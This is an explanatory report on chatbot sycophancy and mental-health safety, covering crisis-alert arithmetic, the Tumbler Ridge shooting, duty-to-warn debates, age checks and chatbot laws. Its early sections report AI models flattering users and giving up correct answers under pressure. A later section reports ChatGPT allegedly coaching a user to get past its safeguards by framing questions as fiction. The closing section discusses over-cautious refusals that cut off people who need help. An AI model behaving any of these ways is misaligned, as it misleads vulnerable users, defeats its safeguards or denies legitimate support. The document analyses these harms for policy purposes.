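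Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss that problem. In both accounts, the company released the update because users in the trial liked it.

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. Days later OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before releases, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a release over a model's behaviour even when the measurements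 looked good.

The withdrawal did not solve the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the restored version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The withdrawn version was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain the cases in which people lost touch with reality over weeks or months.

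### Where sycophancy starts

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that much of models' sycophancy arises before preference training, which many researchers blame for it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using copies that developers had released after each stage of training. In one test, they asked the models for personal advice and measured how often they validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise.

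| Model | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came when developers trained the models on examples of good answers. The pretraining figures are only roughly comparable, because the pretrained models needed a different prompt and often wrote incoherent text, which the researchers excluded. Across three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

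Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that every model they tested was influenced by a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", even before any training in conversation. Those early versions rarely dropped a correct answer when the user merely objected, but every later version did so more often. If the objection named another answer, most later versions abandoned answers they had strongly favoured almost as readily as uncertain ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, however, the early versions gave way most often. That test used objections backed by reasons and citations, which may explain the difference.

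Neither study rules out the thumbs-up score as a cause of the GPT-4o update's sycophancy. The models were much smaller than ChatGPT's, and their developers did not train them on clicks from millions of users. But the findings suggest that removing such a score would still leave a lot of sycophancy, as OpenAI found when it restored the March version.

### Training against particular failures

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored each answer for sycophancy and used the scores in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score in a fixed test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. That test alone is weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model on a similar measure. Early results from real use are more convincing. In random samples of replies, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common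 for paying users. OpenAI measured this itself, so the result depends on its definition of sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective penalty, which would subtract points for agreement only when the user is wrong, and only enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not trained a model this way. The method would need software that reliably detects agreement. If the software missed some ways of endorsing a belief, the model could learn to use them.

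In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors. Some wrote ideal answers to messages about mental health, while others analysed or rated the model's replies. The table shows how much less often the updated model gave undesired answers.

| Subject | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with August's GPT-5 | Real use, compared with August's GPT-5 |
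|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 94% | 80% |

The figures for the automated test are calculated from the compliance rates that OpenAI published. The clinicians' ratings use a different baseline, so their lower figures don't prove that the automated test overstates the improvement. Still, OpenAI trained the model with the same guides to good and bad answers that the test uses, so the clinicians' ratings and the estimates from real use are better evidence that the failure rate fell. OpenAI tested the updated model as a whole, so the figures can't show how much the clinician-written answers contributed.

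Outside researchers also found improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better and gave advice suited to the condition, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Such gains can disappear in a later version. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to prompts about eating disorders three times as often as GPT-5.

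### Partial answers instead of refusals

Older safety training taught a model either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request seemed acceptable. Refusing can fail the people it is meant to protect. Someone who has swallowed too many tablets and asks what will happen needs to be told immediately to call an ambulance, and "I can't help with that" doesn't tell them. If one in 200 people who ask about overdoses is in danger, refusing everyone probably doesn't help that person and also denies ordinary health information to the other 199.

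OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completions, which is based on whether the answer is safe rather than on a guess about the user's intention. The model learns to help as much as it can without including anything the safety policy forbids. For example, if a mother asks how much of her son's medicine would be dangerous, the model could give her the maximum dose on the label, the signs of an overdose and whom to call, without stating a lethal dose.

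OpenAI reports that the method made answers more helpful and the remaining failures less severe. Most of the other remedies have only been tested for how often failures occur. However, the system card gives no figure for severity, and it mentions improvements mainly for requests with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as questions about biology. GPT-5's main model also did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers considered the sexual exploitation failures low in severity.

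Safe completions could still allow a model to encourage a harmful act if the response contained no forbidden details, unless training also treated approval of such an act as unsafe. A filter for dangerous instructions could miss the same kind of response.

### Routing, reminders and long conversations

Another remedy is to change models partway through a conversation. By October 2025 OpenAI had begun rerouting sensitive conversations to reasoning models, as planned, but it did not publish a separate measure of the effect.

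Some indirect evidence suggests that the switch could help. When OpenAI added known tricks for getting past safety training to requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5's reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and its main model 6.6%. But switching can only help if the software detects the distress. Suppose the ordinary model fails 5% of distressed users, the safer one fails 1%, and the software detects 80% of these users. If the ordinary model fails detected and missed users equally often, switching reduces the overall rate from 5% to 1.8%. But if the missed users only hint at their distress, and the ordinary model fails 20% of them, the rate falls only to 4.8%.

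ChatGPT also suggests taking a break during long sessions. OpenAI has not published a test of these reminders, and users can ignore them. A fixed limit on chat length would be harder to ignore, and starting a new chat would remove the earlier messages that make another agreeable reply more likely. But the limit could also cut someone off during a crisis, and the new chat might lack the warning signs from the old one.

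OpenAI has also tried to make the model itself more reliable in long conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training and the safety summaries introduced in May 2026. These summaries are short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a separate model. ChatGPT receives them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

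In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. As with its estimates from real use, OpenAI gives the change but not the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how many responses in these invented situations were still unsafe.

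The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and a wrong note about a suicide attempt could affect several later conversations. They also store the kind of information that many users most want a company to delete. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, but it has to keep some record of a crisis to recognise its signs a week later.

### Cooler personas and lost companions

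Developers can also make a chatbot less like a friend. In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, users became less attached to the colder versions, but their emotional health was no different after a month. A colder persona therefore reduces attachment, which may lead to harm, but there is no good evidence that it reduces harm.

OpenAI has mostly changed how the chatbot responds to a user's affection. When a user says he prefers talking to AI, OpenAI's example of a good reply includes the line "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". In the same reply, the chatbot still claims to be glad that he enjoys their conversations, so it discourages dependence but keeps its human manner.

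GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users felt they had lost a friend. By October 2025 Altman was saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and users could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky". That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under pressure to grow may well restore the warmth it had removed. Test results for the default personality also may not apply to the one a user chooses.

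Similar changes had already hurt users of the companion app Replika. Years earlier, when the app began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies", a former OpenAI researcher recalled. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, and many users complained that their companions had become cold or seemed like strangers. The company restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before the change. Removing sexual content may have protected some users, particularly minors, but the sudden change harmed others emotionally.

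OpenAI faced the same difficulty with GPT-4o. It had brought the model back once after protests, then announced in January 2026 that GPT-4o would be retired on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. That figure shows how many people could have been affected, not how many suffered lasting distress. Many users objected that the newer GPT-5.2 was cold. Retiring GPT-4o took away something its most attached users relied on, but it ended the risk of leaving them with a chatbot known for validating almost anything.

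OpenAI could have learned more by randomly splitting users into two groups, withdrawing the model from one group a month before the other, and offering support to both. Comparing the groups during that month would have shown whether losing the model made people lonelier, and whether the effect faded.

### Keeping facts away from the model

A product can't reveal a fact from memory if it never stored it. Leaving out irrelevant facts also seems to do little harm to the product's writing. When researchers added such facts to GPT-5's memory, it leaked more, but its messages were no more complete. Users can limit what is stored by using temporary chats, which normally add nothing to the product's memory. The company may still keep a copy for a while, though, so temporary chats protect users from awkward disclosures in later answers more than from a court order or a data breach.

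Products often give the model its memories as one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested having another model first sort the list under headings such as health, work and housing, which keeps the facts but presents them differently. The paper tested this with seven models on the PersistBench questions. It also tested supplying only memories whose meaning was close enough to the question.

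| How the model received memories | Irrelevant memories affected the answer | Model failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | about 50% | 24.4% |
| Headings added where needed | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Headings lowered the failure rate modestly. When the sorting model could add its own headings, they also helped the models use relevant memories. With either kind of heading, the rate of sycophancy caused by stored beliefs stayed at about 95%. Supplying fewer memories worked far better against failures caused by irrelevant memories, but it removed most of the personalisation people want. PersistBench is weighted towards difficult questions, so the differences between methods are more informative than the rates themselves.

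Headings and written instructions have the same weakness, because the model still receives every fact and may use it. Instructions to protect privacy, for example, were much less effective at preventing models from hinting at sensitive facts than from stating them directly. A rule that ordinary software enforces before the model receives anything doesn't depend on the model to follow it.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes such a rule for an assistant that talks to several people on its owner's behalf. The software records who was present when the assistant learned each fact. It later supplies the fact only if everyone in the current conversation was already in that audience:

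V ⊆ A

The software supplies a stored fact only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to the fact's recorded audience. If a tenant tells his assistant in private that he has multiple sclerosis, the recorded audience is only him. When the assistant later answers a message from his landlord, the landlord is also in the conversation, so the software withholds the diagnosis. If the software can't tell who is present, it supplies only facts marked as public.

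In 79 invented scenarios, the software never put a forbidden fact into the text prepared for the model. The rule guarantees this if the software works properly, so the test checks the programming, not how often real assistants leak. The software withheld all non-public facts in the six scenarios where it was unclear who was present and the six with inconsistent evidence. Liu has not released the full system, so outsiders can't yet repeat the test on it.

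The rule also withholds facts that would be safe to share. If the tenant has told his sister and his brother about his illness separately, the assistant can't mention it when all three are talking, because neither recorded audience includes everyone. Liu accepts this because working out that both siblings already know would require the software to judge what the facts mean, and it could make mistakes.

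A more serious gap is that the rule checks only who is in the conversation, not who will read a letter written there. If the tenant privately asks for a letter about the boiler, he is the only person present, so the model receives the diagnosis and may include it. Most of the privacy tests simulate this situation. To cover it, the product would have to count the landlord as present once the tenant named him as the recipient. But then it would also withhold the diagnosis from a letter requesting a grab rail, unless the tenant approved its use.

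Emotional harm and encouragement of harmful acts are harder to prevent this way. Software can check whether a landlord is on a list, but another model or a person has to interpret a warm reply to decide whether it endorses a dangerous plan.

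## Detecting danger, involving other people, and legal duties

Better training makes bad answers less common, but it doesn't involve anyone else when a user is in danger. Companies therefore also scan chats for signs of danger, and an alert can trigger a helpline message or notify a human reviewer, a parent or the police. People in danger are a small minority of users, so even a very accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms.

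### The arithmetic of crisis alerts

A crisis classifier is a model that reads a message or part of a conversation and scores how likely the user is to be in danger. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, then choose a threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Its sensitivity is the share of people in danger it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it does not flag. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also causes more false alarms.

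Suppose that both figures are 99%, which is probably optimistic. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If those are the people in danger, a million users include 1,500 of them and 998,500 others. The classifier flags 1,485 of the first group and 9,985 of the second, so only about 13% of its 11,470 alerts are correct. In general, the share of correct alerts is

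sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

where s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and π is the share of users in danger.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are correct (13%), because nearly all the errors are false alarms. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase that share to about 60%. Scanning single messages would lower it to less than 5% at the original specificity, because OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in only 0.05% of messages.

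A company can have people review the alerts before acting on them. The table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

| Arrangement | Final alerts per million users | Correct alerts | People in danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 11,470 | 13% | 15 |
| Classifier, then reviewers who are right 80% of the time | 3,185 | 37% | 312 |
| Classifier, then reviewers who are right 90% of the time | 2,335 | 57% | 164 |
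| Classifier alone, with 99.9% specificity | 2,484 | 60% | 15 |

Adding reviewers who are right 90% of the time removes four-fifths of the alerts, but about eleven times as many people in danger go unnoticed. Real reviewers may do worse, because they read the same words as the classifier and usually know nothing else about the user, so both could mistake a novelist's suicidal narrator for a person in danger.

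With 800 million weekly users, the classifier would raise about 9.2 million alerts a week. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 19,000 people working full time. A company with fewer reviewers has to raise the alert threshold or leave some alerts unread, and either way it will miss more people at risk.

Whether 13% is good enough depends on what an alert does. Someone who sees a helpline number by mistake loses a few seconds. If every alert sent police to the user's home, there would be nearly seven unnecessary visits for every visit to a person in danger. A company therefore needs a much higher threshold for calling the police than for showing a helpline number.

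### The account OpenAI closed before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educator and five students at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canadian ministers. Software detected the account, and reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) adds that OpenAI tries not to refer too many cases because an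 unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

The classifier had therefore detected her, and the disputed decision came afterwards, when people applied OpenAI's threshold for referral. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so a case can qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed, but OpenAI did not answer. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would also recheck old cases under the new criteria, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

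OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return also failed, because it missed her second account. Altman later apologised to the victims for the company's failure to alert the police, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*.

The chatbot's replies may also have been dangerous. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised the shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) recounts another media report, from November, which alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on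 3D-printed weapon accessories. If these accounts are accurate, a safer model would have mattered at least as much as a call to the police.

Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny* reports that police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, though the guns were later back there. Another warning might have added little to what police knew, or it might have led them to remove the guns again.

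Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. If one user in a million is planning an attack, a classifier with 99% sensitivity and specificity would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each such user it correctly flags. With 99.99% specificity, there would still be about 100. To judge OpenAI's threshold fairly, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts it closed in the same months and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone.

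### The case for and against a duty to warn

Some professionals already have a legal duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The question is whether a chatbot company should have a similar duty.

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that the company may be the only one that knows about the danger, because a teenager may tell a chatbot about a plan she hides from everyone else. OpenAI already scans conversations and has people review some of them, so the duty would apply to information it has already seen. Closing an account doesn't remove the danger, and Van Rootselaar opened another after hers was closed. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the decision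 not to refer her "a missed opportunity" but acknowledged that protecting users' privacy is difficult.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against such a duty because it would encourage companies to monitor people more closely, and a low threshold would expose innocent users to police investigations. The same reasoning would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, since technology companies handle those too. The human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo has also warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police.

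The comparison with therapists is also weak because a therapist knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions and rarely has more than a few dozen patients at once. A chatbot company has text from hundreds of millions of people, some of whom are writing violent fiction. If users expect the company to report them, those with the most to hide may say less or switch to an open model on their own computer, where nobody monitors what they write. The resulting drop in alerts could be mistaken for a drop in danger.

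Geist would instead require companies to publish their criteria for contacting the police and how many times they do so each year. Publication alone would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025, but it would have let outsiders object to the threshold before the shooting. Canadian ministers apparently had to summon the company afterwards to learn its policy. A narrow duty to report specific, serious threats, with published criteria, is easier to defend than a duty to report every alarming conversation.

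Canada has also shown how protecting privacy can conflict with preventing harm. In 2026 four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, partly because people had trouble accessing, correcting and deleting their personal information. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, treated an organisation's duty to disclose risks as a separate issue. In practice the two issues are connected, because a company can't recognise a threat that builds up over several weeks if it has deleted the earlier messages.

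### Parents, trusted contacts and age checks

Alerting a parent is less drastic than calling the police. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a child's, and OpenAI says its software scans for signs of severe distress or self-harm. An alert worked in Emma's case, where school software flagged her funeral plan and her father intervened. But a parent may be the cause of the distress. A boy who tells a chatbot that his father hits him could be in more danger if his father gets the alert.

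An adult could instead choose a trusted contact in advance, such as a sister or a friend. This fits the theory of contextual integrity well, because the user decides who should know and under what conditions. It would not help users who have nobody to name, which is more likely if they are isolated.

Rules for teenagers only work if the company knows who the teenagers are. It can ask for a birthdate, estimate age from behaviour or a photograph, or check an identity document. A child can lie about a birthdate, while a document check requires everyone to hand over more personal data. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes what companies have chosen to do:

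- OpenAI predicts age from how people use ChatGPT and restricts the accounts of those it identifies as under 18.
- Google lets children under 13 use Gemini only through an account that a parent controls.
- Meta lets parents block its AI characters and see which topics a teenager discusses with them.
- Character.AI has banned open-ended chats for minors since 2025.

JCOTS complains that companies reveal little about how well these measures work, and it gives no error rates itself. Common Sense Media rates all these companies' chatbots "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" despite the controls, but its ratings cover the whole product and don't measure how often it gets a user's age wrong. Parents' groups and others that JCOTS consulted said some controls don't work well for parents.

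An invented example shows what the missing error rates would mean. If 8% of a chatbot's users were minors, and its age check recognised 90% of minors and 95% of adults, then among 1,000 users it would correctly restrict 72 minors, miss 8 and wrongly restrict 46 adults. About 61% of the restricted users would be minors. The equivalent figure for crisis alerts is only 13%, because people in crisis are much rarer than minors. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies its rules for teenagers, so it misses fewer minors but restricts more adults.

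Even a perfect age check would not have protected Bowen Wan, who was 31. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, points out that age limits also do not specify what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

### What the laws require

American states have moved faster than Congress. New York passed the first law specifically on companion chatbots in 2025, and California followed with SB 243 the same year. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, several of them modelled on California's. Congress had passed none, although the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act.

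| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Evidence for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Crisis protocol and reminders that the chatbot isn't human | None required |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Crisis protocol, with extra protections for minors | Yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened September 2025 | Companies must answer questions about safety | Whatever the commission publishes |
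| Italian action against Replika's maker | Order in 2023, fine in 2025 | Lawful use of personal data | The regulator's findings |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from defective products | Documents disclosed in court |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Before Parliament in autumn 2026 | Crisis protocol and steps to reduce harmful output | Published safety plans |
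| Virginia's SB 796 | Not passed in 2026 | Crisis protocol and incident reports | Reports to the attorney general |

New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and respond to them. California requires a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and it bans sexually explicit material for users the company knows are minors. The chatbot must also remind minors every three hours that it is not a person and that they should take a break. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators, at the industry's request, added exemptions for products such as smart speakers and video games. JCOTS warns that no technical agency exists to define vague terms like "reasonable efforts", and that state attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce these laws.

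As part of an inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots, limit harm to children and inform parents. The inquiry doesn't set rules for how companies must behave. The answers could be very useful to researchers, but only if the commission publishes them.

European regulators used data-protection law before they had rules on chatbots. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Replika had no age check at the time of the order, and that the one Luka added later had defects. This is one of the few outside examinations of a companion app's age check, though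 it did not produce an error rate.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, an issue American courts are still arguing about. An injured person can claim compensation for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm without showing that the maker was careless. The person must still prove a defect and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must write these rules into national law, and the old rules continue to apply to products marketed before the cut-off date. If a chatbot changes every few weeks, lawyers may well dispute which version determines whether the old rules apply.

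Canada's Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot companies to reduce harmful output, including encouragement of violence. In some crises, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. The bill had not become law by the end of September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general wants changes to the criminal code, but the law professor Robert Diab thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough. Department of Justice Canada's official statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill could affect.

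Virginia's SB 796 came closest to a general duty to warn. It would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. If a company had used the classifier described earlier without human review, about 87% of those notifications would have been about people who were not in danger.

### Which rules would produce evidence

Most of these laws rely heavily on notices, which don't show whether anyone is safer. A user who chats for two hours every night would never see a three-hour reminder. A chatbot that claims to have feelings could also weaken the reminder's effect. Lawmakers could find out whether reminders help by requiring companies to randomly vary the timing among users and compare the results.

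California's count of crisis referrals is a small improvement. But if 87% of alerts are false, the total will mostly reflect the classifier's mistakes. The count could rise because more users are in danger or because the company lowered its threshold. A company whose classifier missed nearly everyone in danger would report a misleadingly low number. The count would be much more informative if companies also had to report the number of users, the threshold and the results of human review.

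Unlike referral counts, incident reports record outcomes. SB 796 would have required companies to report, within 15 days, any death, suicide attempt or serious injury they knew to be linked to a chatbot. However, companies often don't know what happens after a chat ends. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but Allmendinger and colleagues note that these reports go to authorities, not the public. According to Geist, the Act doesn't treat general chatbots such as ChatGPT as high-risk, although providers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

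Making companies' failures public can change what they do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. AI companies also narrowed gaps in accuracy between groups of people after an independent audit published them. But disclosure can become routine. After American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to mention such risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches.

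C-34's safety plans could therefore be valuable or nearly useless. They would have to include evidence that each measure works. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) argues that Parliament should also require companies to test their safeguards and document serious failures, and should give the regulator the power and expertise to check the evidence. Without those requirements, a company could cite the number of helpline messages it displayed as proof that its measures work.

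An audit could measure what companies can't easily learn from their own alerts, such as how many people in danger the classifier misses. This is hard because missed cases are rare. In the earlier example, the classifier misses 15 people among 988,530 unflagged users, so auditors who read the private conversations of 100,000 of them would expect to find one or two. Auditors could instead send simulated users with known risks through the live product and count how many alerts they trigger. This protects privacy, but the accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

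It is also hard to find someone to answer questions. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none named the person or office accountable for responsible AI. Their technical documents contained little about how the companies protected individual users.

JCOTS recommends yearly reports on users' complaints, and reports of crisis referrals and bad responses to people in crisis. It also recommends that Virginia's public mental health services record crises linked to digital products. Those records would provide the data on outcomes that chatbot companies lack, but like the Danish case notes, they would need to be compared with data on patients who used chatbots and came to no harm. The proposed federal SAFE BOTs Act includes a four-year study of chatbots' risks and benefits for children's mental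 health, but would also stop states from passing their own laws on the same subjects.

### Whether liability deters useful support

Suppose one supportive conversation in a million leads to a claim that costs the company $10 million. The expected cost of each supportive conversation is then $10, probably far more than the company earns from it. The company could avoid most of that cost by having the system give a helpline number and end the conversation. Nobody would sue over the helpful conversation this prevented, so the company has a reason to be too cautious.

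Dehaas argues in *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech* that C-34's heavy fines would lead companies to filter anything close to breaking the rules, including lawful answers from ChatGPT. He cites a study of comments deleted from political and news pages after the EU tightened its rules for online platforms, which found that 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments in Germany were legal. But platforms and page owners also delete lawful comments because they are spam or insults, so the figure doesn't show how many deletions the EU's changes caused. Comparing deletions before and after those changes would be better evidence, though it would still concern comments rather than emotional support.

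Companies probably do have an incentive to be too cautious, but its strength depends on how the law works. Neither the EU directive nor American product law makes a company pay for every bad outcome, because the injured person has to show that the product was defective. If courts accept good test results as evidence of a sound design, a company can reduce its risk by improving its answers instead of withholding them. Laws that require only a crisis protocol give companies less reason to improve their answers, since providing a helpline number is the cheapest way to comply.

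How much users would lose is also uncertain. Trials have found short-term benefits from purpose-built therapy chatbots, but the evidence for general ones is much weaker. Regulators could at least check for excessive caution by requiring companies to report how often their chatbots cut off or redirect people who were not in danger. A test for this could build on VERA-MH, which already includes ten simulated users with no suicide risk.
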